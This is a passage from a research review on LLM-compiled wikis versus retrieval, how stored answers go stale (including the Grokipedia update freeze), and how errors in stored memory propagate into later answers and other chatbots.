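### Grant rules and a machine-learning course

Two smaller studies also favour wikis. *LLM-Compiled Wikis for Cross-Institutional Policy Retrieval* (Zhang, 2026) used 28 questions about the grant policies of Chinese universities. According to Cochran's summary, the wiki scored 0.242 on citation recall, against 0.095 for a word-matching search. Citation recall usually means the share of statements that their citations fully support. The wiki also gave the model much less text to read per question, the reverse of Cochran's result. Zhang's system retrieved wiki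 pages by search instead of sending an agent to browse. Both recall scores are low, though, and the one the wiki beat is very low.

Wright (2026), in *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes*, compared a wiki with RAG on 59 questions about a course at the University of Virginia. Claude Opus 5 answered the questions, and GPT-5 mini scored the answers. The wiki averaged 9.95 out of 10 and RAG 9.05. GPT-5 mini also found that every claim could be traced to the text the model had been given in 98% of the wiki's answers and 81% of RAG's. On the 14 questions that needed more than one page, this was 100% for the wiki and 64% for RAG.

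Wright acknowledges that the comparison was lopsided. For every question, the wiki system received the same fixed set of pages, which covered everything the questions asked about, so it couldn't pick the wrong page. RAG had to choose five of 21 fragments. Those fragments seem to come from the same 12 wiki pages, since RAG's two failed searches returned pages such as the wiki's index. If so, both systems were reading compiled text, and the study compares whole pages with fragments of them, so it can't show whether compiling helps.

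Wright found that in nine of RAG's 11 answers with untraceable claims, the search had found the right material but the model had added details of its own. Wright suspects that short excerpts lead a model to fill in the surrounding text. Another possibility is that the model added just as much when given whole pages, but that those pages were more likely to contain what it added.

### Why the results disagree

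| Study | Material | How the model reads the wiki | Alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran | 24 papers | An agent browses | One search, or one per part of the question | Wiki far ahead of the first, barely ahead of the second |
| Huerta | 80 documents per topic | All at once | One search | RAG ahead |
| Ming and colleagues | Thousands of short passages | An agent browses | Seven other systems | Wiki ahead, except on single documents |
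| Zhang | Grant policies | Retrieved pages | Word-matching search | Wiki ahead |
| Wright | 12 wiki pages | Fixed pages | One search over fragments | Wiki ahead |

How the model reads the wiki seems to matter most. In the Tencent experiment, the same pages scored above every rival when an agent followed the links and below ordinary RAG when it didn't. The reading method also affects cost. Browsing made Cochran's wiki 21 times as expensive per question as RAG, while the Tencent system answered about as fast as RAG did. (Its makers report time and not tokens.)

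A wiki may beat a single search only because a single search is weak, as Cochran's split questions suggest. Ming and colleagues address this objection best, because they also gave an agent the ordinary passages. Word matching did slightly better than vector search on AuthTrace, so Zhang's word-matching baseline may be stronger than it sounds.

The effect of size is harder to assess. Huerta says the score fell from 4.38 on the insurance articles to 3.46 on the invented documents because there were more invented documents and the model lost track of the relevant passage among them. But the insurance articles came to about 67,000 tokens, and the invented documents to between 55,000 and 95,000 per topic. The shortest topic, with less text than the insurance articles, scored only 3.58. The number of documents may matter more than their total length, or the invented ones may be harder to tell apart.

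Answer length could explain some of Cochran's results but not the F1 scores, because F1 penalises extra words. The choice of judge can also change a close result. Gemini gave the wiki nearly full marks on everything, and Cochran's second prediction would have failed if Gemini had been the only judge.

Overall, the evidence favours a wiki for questions that connect several documents, provided that an agent can navigate it and someone has repaired its links. For a detail from a single document, retrieval does at least as well and requires less setup. The second conclusion is safer because compiled pages, like triples, lose details.

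### Truth and support

Some of these scores measure whether an answer is correct, and others only whether the cited text supports it. Lewis et al. and Ming et al. compared answers with reference answers, which is the closest any of these scores come to measuring truth. Huerta's questions also have reference answers. A model scored the responses, but in a check of 100, its score matched a human's exactly in 75 cases and was within one point in 99.

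Zhang's citation recall, Cochran's claim-by-claim check and Wright's traceability test all measure whether sources support the claims in an answer. In Cochran's check, a wiki claim passed if it matched the machine-written page it cited, even if that page had misread the paper. Wright's 1-to-10 score is meant to measure correctness against the course material, but almost every wiki answer got close to full marks, so the score can't separate good answers from very good ones.

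Scores from a model are least reliable when the facts are new, as they would be in a wiki built from this week's news. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (2026), which deals with keeping wikis current, found that a model judging facts more recent than its training rewarded fluent writing over accuracy.

Even the reference answers are right only if the documents are. In Huerta's main test the documents are fiction, so an answer counts as correct if it agrees with an invented source. Nobody in these experiments planted a false document to test whether the compiler or the search system would detect it.

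## How stored answers go out of date

The documents in these experiments stayed the same throughout. In ordinary use, documents and the facts they describe change, so a store that was accurate when its builders checked it gradually becomes less accurate.

A stored claim is stale if it was right when checked but no longer is, usually because the world has changed. For example, a page that describes a company as privately owned becomes false on the day the company first sells shares to the public.

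Two other problems count as staleness here because they also require somebody to return to a finished entry. First, a source can change. A wiki compiled from OpenAI's 722 manuscripts on the day of their release would have cited the three that the company soon withdrew. Its claims would have matched their sources when checked, although the results may never have been true. Second, the tools that read the store can change. Many systems look up entries by comparing vectors, and vectors from two different models aren't comparable. If an operator uses a new model for incoming questions but keeps the old vectors for the entries, the lookup will return the wrong pages, even though every page is as accurate as before.

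### How fast a store ages

Some facts, such as the number-one song, change every week, and others, such as a tax threshold, change about once a year. The year of the first moon landing will never change. But PAQ's answer for the year astronauts last landed there, 1972, has been right for more than half a century and will become wrong at the next landing.

Suppose that each fact changes at random, on average λ times a year, and that the operator rechecks and corrects the whole store every *T* years. A claim that was right at the last renewal is still right *t* years later with probability e^(−λ*t*), so it is stale with probability 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Averaging over the time from one renewal to the next gives:

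average stale share = (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λ*t*)) d*t* = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

If a fact changes once every five years on average, the yearly rate of change, λ, is 0.2. With yearly renewal, the stale share rises from zero just after a renewal to 18% just before the next, and averages 1 − 0.18127/0.2, or about 9.4%. With quarterly renewal, λ*T* (the rate times the years between renewals) is 0.05, and the average falls to 1 − 0.04877/0.05, or about 2.5%. When λ*T* is small, the average is about λ*T*/2, so renewing twice as often roughly halves the stale share.

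| How often the fact changes, on average | Renewed yearly | Quarterly | Weekly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 98% | 92% | 37% | 7% |
| Once a year | 37% | 12% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Once in five years | 9.4% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For many stores, renewal matters more than a better check at build time. In the earlier worked example, one checker left 2.3% of claims wrong. If the store's claims change once in five years and the operator renews the store yearly, about 11% of them will be wrong on average. Adding a second, independent checker reduces that figure only to about 10%, while renewing quarterly with the original checker reduces it to about 5%.

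The formula assumes that each renewal catches every change and adds no new errors, and that a changed fact never changes back. It also treats changes as random, but elections and tax years have known dates, so an operator can schedule the recheck after them. The formula gives the share of stale entries, which can be very different from the share of stale answers. If 10% of a store's entries change weekly, the rest never change, and the operator renews the store once a year, about 10% of the entries are stale on average. But if half of all questions are about the entries that change weekly, about 49% of the answers will be out of date.

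### The Grokipedia freeze

The formula also assumes that renewal continues. Grokipedia stopped renewing its articles without announcing it, and DiResta and Robertson found no article that had changed after 24 April 2026.

DiResta and Robertson became suspicious when they saw suggested corrections that had been waiting for more than six weeks, on a site where the median decision had once taken about three minutes. Grok might have been avoiding sensitive subjects, so they tried an uncontroversial one. SpaceX had first sold shares to the public on 12 June, but its entry didn't mention this, so they suggested adding it. Their suggestion joined similar ones in the queue, some of which had been there since the day after the sale.

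Next they looked at popular pages, where they thought updates were most likely. Grokipedia publishes no ranking, but its search box suggests the most-viewed pages whose titles contain a given word. Using the 10,000 most common title words, they collected over 300,000 pages. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, and together they had 225,496 suggestions. No decision on these suggestions was dated within the previous three months, and 13,002 suggestions were still waiting. On the entry for ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April, the day they arrived, and had decided nothing since. Decisions had also stopped on the entries for leading politicians from both US parties and for a second-division football club, so the subject of an article doesn't explain the halt.

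Spam doesn't seem to explain it either. About 97% of the submissions were labelled as factual updates, and before the freeze Grok had approved or implemented roughly three quarters of the suggestions with that label. The label doesn't prove that a suggestion was sound, but after April people sent only about 216 suggestions a week, a tiny fraction of what Grok had been handling. At that rate, only about 3,000 of the 13,002 suggestions can have arrived from May onwards, so a backlog had apparently built up before decisions stopped altogether.

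Finally, DiResta and Robertson checked whether the articles were still changing and only the queue had broken. They compared copies of about 480 pages that the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, had saved before and after 24 April. None of the body text had changed. If even 1% of all pages had changed, a random sample of 480 would almost certainly have included a changed page. The archived pages weren't a random sample, but they were probably better known than most, which would make changes more likely.

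Grok's own suggestions, 58% of the total, had already stopped in stages between March and mid-April. This suggests the shutdown began inside the company before users noticed. DiResta and Robertson could not tell whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had abandoned the project.

Updates resumed in late September. On 1 October, *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Grokipedia was accepting edits again and had a new home page listing recent changes. The recovery was only partial, since in November Adair still described Grokipedia's articles as "often out of date".

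Grokipedia's freeze on updates had lasted about five months. If its facts change once in five years on average, about 8% of the claims that were right in April would have become wrong by then, though nobody has measured the rate. Similarweb, a web analytics company, estimated that the site had 6.7 million visits in June. Some frequent contributors complained online, but Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) exaggerates only slightly in its headline.

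Readers can hardly tell whether a publisher is still maintaining an article, because it looks the same either way. Showing the date of the last edit would help only a little, since an accurate article on a medieval battle may need no edits for years. The date of the last check would be more useful, provided the publisher records it even when the check changes nothing.

### Proofs that stop compiling

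A formal proof can stop working even though its theorem is still true, because its code relies on definitions, theorems and tactics that other people continue to change. If a library's maintainers rename the theorem `has_prime_factor` to `exists_prime_factor`, every proof that cites the old name fails. Substituting the new name is easy. But if the maintainers restate the theorem in a more general form, or change what a tactic does, somebody may have to rewrite part of each proof that uses that theorem or tactic.

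*Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes how the maintainers of Lean's shared library handle such changes. Under their deprecation system, an old name generally keeps working for a time but produces a warning that gives its replacement. Programs called linters point out common faults directly to contributors, which leaves less for reviewers to find. The maintainers also redesign parts of the library so that it compiles faster, and they write tools to help them sort new contributions.

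They need this automation because the library has grown. According to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019), it went from 15,000 to 140,000 lines in its first two years, with 73 contributors and 11 maintainers. That is about 13,000 lines per maintainer, and at the same ratio the 1.9 million lines of 2025 would have needed about 150 maintainers. The comparison is rough because the early figure leaves out blank lines and comments. Even when the library was much smaller, van Doorn and Ebner (2020), in *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics*, observed that expert users maintained most large libraries of this kind and that the work took them significant time. A new version of the language can require even more work. Lean 4 could not run code written for Lean 3, so volunteers had to translate all of Mathlib, which they finished doing in 2023.

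The owner of a finished proof can avoid most of this by recording the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib it needs. The proof will then still compile with them, but it will be hard to combine with newer work, and if the old kernel has a soundness bug, somebody still has to recheck the proof with a corrected one. The choice between keeping old versions and updating is more pressing for machine-written libraries because they contain so much code to maintain, though agents that can write it so quickly can presumably repair it too.

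Grokipedia's entry on SpaceX triggered no error message when the company sold its shares. Broken proof code is easier to detect, because Lean reports an error where the proof fails. But if a definition changes, later proofs may still compile even though their theorems now mean something slightly different.

### Fresh answers from old information

A model that answers from memory can also be out of date, because its weights reflect the world as it was when training ended. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the right answer had reversed. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old rule that judges should defer to federal agencies' reading of unclear laws. When 12 models answered questions about the medical cases without any documents, they were almost always right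 about reversals that were already well established when they were trained. On recent reversals, accuracy fell to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 76% for GPT-4o, though those questions may also have been harder for other reasons.

Searching the web helps, but old pages stay online next to new ones. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on difficult questions about changing facts. GPT-5.4, the best of them, answered 49% correctly from memory and 70% with search.

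They then looked for the cause of each remaining error by the two best systems. They checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence, and ran the model again with only the right pages. If it succeeded, they added the other pages and reran it. Most often, the model could answer from the right pages alone but failed when it also had conflicting ones, so better search alone would not have fixed those errors.

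Some of the apparent errors were faults in the answer key. In 76% of these faults, the right answer had changed since somebody wrote the key, and in another 10% the recorded web pages no longer supported it. An answer key goes out of date just as a store does, so a researcher who doesn't recheck it will mark current answers as wrong.

### What an outdated passage does to an answer

If a compiled wiki gains a new page but keeps an old one on the same subject, a model may read both. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HoH*. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, found sentences in which a fact had changed, and had a model write a question with a current and an outdated answer. They then gave models the current passage, two irrelevant ones and, in half of the comparison, the outdated passage. The prompt included the current date, each document's date and an instruction to prefer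 the most current information.

| Model | Right, current passage only | Wrong, current passage only | Right, outdated passage added | Wrong, outdated passage added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 4% | 81% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 5% | 69% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 4% | 54% | 20% |

The remaining responses were some form of "I don't know." Adding four more irrelevant passages lowered the largest model's score by less than half a point, so the extra length wasn't the problem. The best order for the passages depended on the model. Llama 3.1 70B was right 88% of the time when the newest passage came first and 74% when it came last, while Qwen did better with the newest passage last (62%, against 41%).

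These models date from 2024, and their successors are much more capable. But Ahmed and his co-authors found that newer models also have trouble when the only document they see is out of date. A model usually sees only one document when it reads from a store that has one page on each subject. The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without a document, then gave it an outdated one. With neutral instructions, 30% of one Llama model's correct answers and 37% of one Qwen model's became wrong. When the instructions said to follow the document, these figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

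The models followed current documents in 97% to 100% of trials, but they mostly failed to judge whether an old document still applied. Telling a model to rely on the stored page should reduce the number of facts it invents, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat an outdated page when it could have answered correctly without it.

### Keeping answers current

An operator can give each claim an expiry date, after which the system must recheck it or stop using it. If a fact changes λ times a year on average, its chance of being stale reaches *p* after −ln(1 − *p*)/λ years. To keep that chance below 5%, the system must recheck a fact that changes once in five years about every three months, and one that changes weekly about every nine hours. λ is hard to estimate, especially for a fact that has never changed.

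Sometimes the date on which a claim stops being valid is known, as when a court overturns a rule. A store should record that date, as Wikidata does, because models can't reliably infer it from a page's publication date. Ahmed and colleagues tested models on 50 cases in which earlier advice was reversed. They gave each model the same old document twice, once with a current date before the change and once with a current date after it. These dates alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also gave the date on which the old advice stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when the date appeared in a sentence and in all 50 when it appeared in a table. Smaller models improved less.

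A system can also recheck an entry whenever its source changes, which avoids rereading the whole store. Ouyang's team used a similar method to find changed facts for their questions. A program compared two versions of an article sentence by sentence and discarded trivial edits. A small model with half a billion parameters then classified each remaining edit by whether it changed a fact, and was right 96.8% of the time. A system could use the same method to choose which stored claims to recheck, but it would need a record of the source behind each claim, which LLMpedia and GPTKB don't have. The method also misses changes that the source doesn't report, such as when a clinic leaves an outdated leaflet online.

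Another approach is to rank newer documents higher in the search results. Without this preference, the search engine that Ouyang's team built returned an outdated document among its top five results for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Reducing the score of older documents cut the share of questions with an outdated result to 50%, but it also cut the share with a current result to 70%. Ahmed and colleagues combined relevance, date and signs that a newer document had replaced an older one. When the dates were accurate, this cut 4.6 to 10 percentage points from the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned.

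Even that modest gain may be overstated. Hu and colleagues point out that in earlier tests, including the one by Ouyang's team, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the right one, so a model could do well by always choosing the newest. On the web, the newest page may be an old claim that an unreliable site has republished with today's date, or it may answer a slightly different question. For example, someone who asks who has won the most Album of the Year Grammys, counting sound engineers, may find a recent page that names Taylor Swift, who has won the most as an artist.

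Live search is better for facts that change faster than an operator can renew them. The cutoff depends on how often each method is wrong. Suppose live answers are wrong 4.5% of the time, the share of false claims in OpenAI's sample of ordinary traffic, and stored claims start with the 2.3% residual error of the worked example. A stored claim is then more accurate than a live answer for about six weeks after each check if it changes once in five years, and for more than two years if it changes once a century.

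To apply such a rule, a program has to recognise which questions are about changing facts, and the wording often doesn't show it. For example, "Who is the president of the USA?" doesn't mention time. GPT-5.4's 30% error rate on the changing facts in Hu's test also suggests that live search may be much less accurate on the questions the program sends to it. For a fact that changes every few months, a page that somebody rechecks each week could well be the safer source.

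## How a stored error passes into later answers

A weekly recheck is good at finding claims that have become outdated, but less good at finding those that were false from the start, because whatever got a false claim past the first check may get it past the next one too. Until somebody notices the error, everyone who asks gets the false claim.

Error inheritance occurs when a false stored claim passes into answers or new entries that rely on it. If a compiled page recommends honey for puppies, a model that reads the page correctly will recommend it too. An answer that draws on several claims inherits an error if any of them is false. A theorem that relies on a wrong definition inherits that error even if its proof is valid.

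### Errors that grow back

Deleting the honey page keeps the error out of later answers, provided no other entry has copied it. Deletion may not be enough when the store contains lessons that a machine drew from its own work. A false rule affects what an agent does, the agent's actions go into its records, and a model that later searches those records for lessons arrives at the same false rule. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

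Suppose an agent doing chores in a simulated house has noted that mugs are always in the cupboard. It now opens cupboards first and rarely looks on the desk, so nearly all its successful searches end at a cupboard. If somebody deletes the rule and has a model summarise the records, the model will probably write the rule again. The error has passed along this chain:

old rule → record of a task → records chosen for the summary → new rule

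NELL's false entries for baked goods spread in much the same way, because the system learned new search phrases from its own entries. Most factual stores are better protected because they draw on outside sources. They lose that protection when they take in their own output. This happens if a wiki's owner saves its answers as new pages, and it happened when Grokipedia cited conversations with Grok.

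### Why an inherited error is hard to notice

An inherited error passes the checks a careful reader might make. The answer cites an entry, the entry contains the claim, and asking again returns the same claim from the same entry.

*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that keeps written records of a user's photos. One record labels a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user asks which photos show frangipani, the assistant finds that record, cites it and returns the wallflower photo. Someone would have to look at the photo to see the mistake, because the answer matches the record.

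### A thousand people ask the same question

Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question. If a system generates a new answer for each person, and each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, it will mislead about 50 people, and almost always between 30 and 70. If it gives everyone the same stored answer, which has a 2% chance of being wrong, it has a 2% chance of misleading all 1,000 people and otherwise misleads nobody.

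On average the stored answer misleads only 20 people, so each person is less likely to be misled when using the store. But some mistakes do more harm when everyone makes them at once. If one voter in twenty has the wrong date for an election, neighbours will probably correct them, but that won't happen if the whole town has the same wrong date.

The obvious reply is that errors in fresh answers aren't independent. Suppose a model with the same 5% error rate always gets 3% of questions wrong and has about a 2% chance of a random slip on each of the others. Fresh generation is then more likely than the stored answer to mislead all 1,000 people.

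| | People misled | Wrong answers that a second try would correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers, independent errors | About 50 | 95% |
| Fresh answers, partly recurring errors | All 1,000 with probability 3%, otherwise about 21 | 39% |
| Stored answer | All 1,000 with probability 2%, otherwise none | 0% |

For strong models, even the second row may overstate the benefit of asking again. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors in Google's test of easy questions recurred on every try, so another try would seldom have corrected them.

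The 1,000 people may also use different chatbots, in which case it matters how often different models make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes joint failure, the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is, from error agreement, the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Multiplying the two gives the share of the pair's errors that comparing their answers would miss.

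Some of the most striking figures on shared mistakes measure only how often failing models choose the same wrong answer, not how often models fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If two models are each wrong 5% of the time and fail independently, both are wrong on only 2.6% of the questions that at least one gets wrong. Even if they chose the same wrong answer in 87% of those joint failures, comparing their answers would expose nearly all their errors.

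In practice, joint failure is much more common than that. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems and compared their patterns of answers. The correlation was 0.65 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and roughly 0.38 to 0.54 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and most of the others. If two models with a 5% error rate had correlations between 0.38 and 0.65, joint failure would be between 26% and 50%. A second chatbot would still expose many errors, but far fewer than if the models' errors were independent.

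Forecasts show even more overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Forecasting also inflates such correlations, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

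Models can also share an error because they learned or looked up the same falsehood, as when several repeated stories that Full Fact had already corrected. Fresh answers can therefore share errors too, and a bad stored page is an extreme case of the same problem.

### Planting errors and following them

Researchers can measure how a stored error affects later answers by putting a known error into the store. Jiang and colleagues did this with an assistant that remembers long conversations containing text and images. They chose questions that the assistant had answered correctly and altered the records behind them. They replaced the right value with a plausible wrong one (distortion), removed the fact (omission), or dropped it when the assistant merged two records (update loss).

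Later answers can differ by chance when a conversation is replayed with a changed record, so the researchers ran each case a second time with a harmless edit that only reordered sentences.

| Planted error | Cases | Still in memory at the end | Wrong answers with the error | Wrong answers with the harmless edit | Share of wrong answers quoting the altered record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 133 | 80% | 45% | 2% | 97% |
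| Omission | 130 | 65% | 28% | 3% | 62% |
| Update loss | 11 | 73% | 45% | 0% | 80% |

Distortions raised the share of wrong answers by 43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 35 to 53). They did more damage than omissions, perhaps because a false value gives the model something definite to repeat. There were too few cases of update loss to conclude much. For 267 answers that had gone wrong, the researchers restored only the missing or altered fact, which corrected 209. All but three of the other 58 were chance changes or errors that also occurred with the harmless edit.

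More than half of the distorted records still led to a right answer. Some distortions disappeared during later updates, and in other cases a second record held the correct fact. Distortions raised the error rate by 68 points when no other evidence was available, but by only 10 when other records or images supported the right answer.

This is a good argument for keeping more than one source for a claim, but the sources have to be independent. A compiled wiki may repeat one misreading on many pages. Jiang and colleagues planted one error at a time and didn't test this case, but they acknowledge that a check against memory would pass a false value that every record contains.

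The assistant was also poor at finding the distortions itself. It found nothing wrong in two thirds of cases when asked to diagnose its answers. When the researchers told it which answers were wrong, it mostly attributed the errors to its own reading, because the record it cited seemed to support the answer.

These experiments show what a stored error can do but don't measure how common such errors are. Jiang and colleagues examined 467 ordinary failures of a smaller version of the system and traced 394 to a cause. In 18% of the traced cases, the assistant had written the record badly, and in another 10% it had damaged the record in a later update. Bad records caused a little over a quarter of the traced failures, and errors in searching for records or using them caused the rest.

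### Memory and the user's next question

A false claim can return later in a conversation because the assistant stored it or because the user believed it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, separated these two causes. They built 15-turn conversations in which a model played the user, and planted a false claim in the assistant's third reply. They continued each conversation in four versions, with the false claim in the assistant's memory, in the reply that the user saw, in both, or in neither.

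Two models with seven billion parameters each repeated the error in their next reply 58 and 64 percentage points more often when it was in both places than in the clean version. Twelve turns later, the differences had shrunk to 4 and 7 points.

This apparent recovery partly reflects a change of subject. When the researchers asked directly about the planted claim, its effects lasted longer. Right after the error, direct questions brought out the false claim 94 and 77 points more often than in the clean version. A user who had moved on to other subjects could easily think the mistake no longer affected the assistant's answers.

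In another test, Xiao and colleagues repaired some conversations shortly after planting the error. Restoring the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining effect on direct questions. Restoring the conversation, including the reply that the user was responding to, removed 27.5%, and doing both removed 98.3%. Correcting a store does not inform people who have already read the false claim, and their next questions may reintroduce it as an assumption.

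The design of the memory also affected whether the error lasted. The error gradually dropped out of a version that rewrote a running summary after every turn, but it stayed in a version that kept each exchange as a separate entry. Encyclopedias and knowledge graphs are more like the second version, since an entry stays the same until somebody changes it.

The models were small, however, and the claims concerned personal matters such as a user's preferences, plans and routines. The study also kept only conversations in which the error had entered the memory, about 120 for each model, so its figures describe what happens after an error is stored but not how often errors are stored.

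### Finding the faulty step

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, studied naturally occurring failures. They recorded every step of four systems that answer questions from past conversations and collected 160 wrong answers. People traced each one to the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to a right answer.

The researchers then had models look for the same step. GPT-5.4 found it in 19% of cases when given the full log at once, 38% when it could follow information from step to step, and 46% when it could search the log freely. The models also had the right answer to the question, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

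A fault in a system called Mem0 shows why the search is difficult. When Mem0 updated a memory, it sometimes changed the date without changing the words. A record that somebody moved house could be worded correctly but give the wrong year.

The researchers used their diagnoses of which step was at fault to rewrite Mem0's instructions, and its score on a standard test rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Automatic rewriting without the diagnoses lowered the score to 44.7%.

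### Keeping the records and discarding the lessons

One way to avoid carrying errors forward in stored conclusions is not to store conclusions. Wang and colleagues tested a design called Anti-Persistence, in which an agent keeps records of its past tasks and their outcomes but no written lessons. For each new task, it finds similar records and either uses them directly or has a model turn them into temporary guidance. The guidance may describe actions that worked, set out a plan or warn against earlier mistakes. The agent chooses among these options by how well each has worked on similar tasks, and discards any guidance afterwards.

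The tests covered household chores in a text-based simulation, online shopping for a described product, and school science tasks. Three open models each went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agents on separate tasks. The table gives average success after the last round across the nine combinations of model and task.

| What the agent keeps | What it reads for a new task | Average success |
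|---|---|---|
| Records | Records | 53.5% |
| Guidance | Guidance | 49.0% |
| Both | Both | 49.3% |
| Records | Records or temporary guidance | 59.9% |

Adding stored guidance to the records lowered average success by about four points. Anti-Persistence scored highest in seven of the nine combinations, and both exceptions involved the model Gemma. On household chores, Reflexion, an older method in which agents write notes on their failures, scored 98.0%, compared with 97.3% for Anti-Persistence. On science tasks, keeping both records and guidance scored 56.3%, compared with 54.1% for Anti-Persistence. Both gaps were within the normal variation between runs.

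Anti-Persistence also made the fewest model calls, at about 9.3 per task compared with 9.5 for records alone.

These comparisons varied more than storage, because only Anti-Persistence could choose how to use its records. A second experiment was fairer because both versions produced guidance for the current task and differed only in whether they kept it for later.

| Model | Task | Success when discarding guidance | Success when storing it |
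|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding did better every time, though by very different margins. The results don't show that reproduced errors were the reason, since a stored rule can be correct for one task but unhelpful for the next.

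Wang and colleagues looked for reproduction more directly. They marked a rule as suspect if the success rate on tasks that used it was at least five points lower than on tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules with a suspect ancestor were more likely to be suspect themselves, by up to 55 points. This fits their theory, but a rule may also look bad because agents use it on harder tasks, and its descendants may come from the same hard tasks. The researchers treat the pattern only as an association.

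Two smaller experiments make the case against storing guidance less clear. On 30 tasks in simulated phone apps, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without stored guidance, 40% with correct guidance and 20% with wrong guidance. Correct guidance helped far more than wrong guidance hurt, so a store with a reliable checker could be worthwhile. On shopping tasks, having GPT-5.5 check guidance before storage raised the success rate with a guidance store from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the checked guidance was added to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

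This doesn't imply that factual stores should also discard what they compile. Anti-Persistence chooses its methods using feedback on whether an agent bought the right product, but someone who receives a wrong date of birth may never find out. Guidance also has to suit the task, while a date of birth is the same for every question, and working it out again each time creates new chances to get it wrong.

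For factual questions, the closest equivalent is a system that keeps source documents and composes each answer from them. On questions that needed several facts, the Tencent wiki beat an agent that searched such documents, which is the opposite of Wang and colleagues' result. They also say that discarding guidance loses the benefit of reusing reliable knowledge, and suggest studying when outside verification would justify keeping the guidance.

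### From Grokipedia to other chatbots

A false claim can also spread beyond the store where it began. Chatbots with web search draw on pages written by other machines, including, by early 2026, some from Grokipedia.

Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, an analysis from a company that sells data on search traffic, counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers in March 2026. Wikipedia had 24.9 million, or 70 times as many, but it had 1,615 times the traffic. Relative to its traffic, Grokipedia received about 23 times as many AI citations as Wikipedia. Most of Grokipedia's citations came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode.

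The count doesn't show how many of these answers were false. In Saeed and Razniewski's audit, Wikipedia contradicted 1.8% of Grokipedia's claims. If each citation passed on one claim and the same rate applied, about 6,400 of those claims would have been false. The real number could be much higher, because the audit covered well-known subjects and chatbots seem to use Grokipedia for more obscure ones.

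*The Guardian* tested this in January 2026. GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions, according to *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*, Ammon News' reprint of the report. Some of the questions were about pay in Iran's Basij paramilitary force and the ownership of a large Iranian foundation. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* adds that Claude's answers had also included content from Grokipedia.

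The best-documented case concerns the historian Sir Richard Evans, an expert witness against the Holocaust denier David Irving in a libel trial. The Guardian's *In Grok we don’t trust*, published a week after Grokipedia opened, used his entry as its first example of the site's problems. For instance, the entry falsely said that he did his doctorate under Theodore Zeldin and succeeded David Cannadine in a Cambridge professorship. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* reports that when ChatGPT later answered questions about Evans, it correctly cited Grokipedia as its source but repeated false claims that others had already discredited.

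In the same test, ChatGPT made stronger allegations about the Iranian state's links to the telecom operator MTN-Irancell than Wikipedia does. This suggests that the wording came from Grokipedia, but it doesn't show that the allegations are false.

ChatGPT didn't cite Grokipedia when the newspaper asked about widely discussed subjects such as the HIV/AIDS epidemic or the attack on the US Capitol. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can compare many other pages on a famous subject, but Grokipedia may be the only detailed source on an obscure one. Its errors would then be like the distorted records in Jiang and colleagues' experiment that no other evidence contradicted.

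Some of Grokipedia's errors came from people. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes finding a claim in her own entry that her Stanford team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She says the claim was fabricated and traces it to the Twitter Files, a series of articles based on Twitter's internal documents. Grokipedia's source was the commentator Mike Benz, so the claim could have passed a check against its source.

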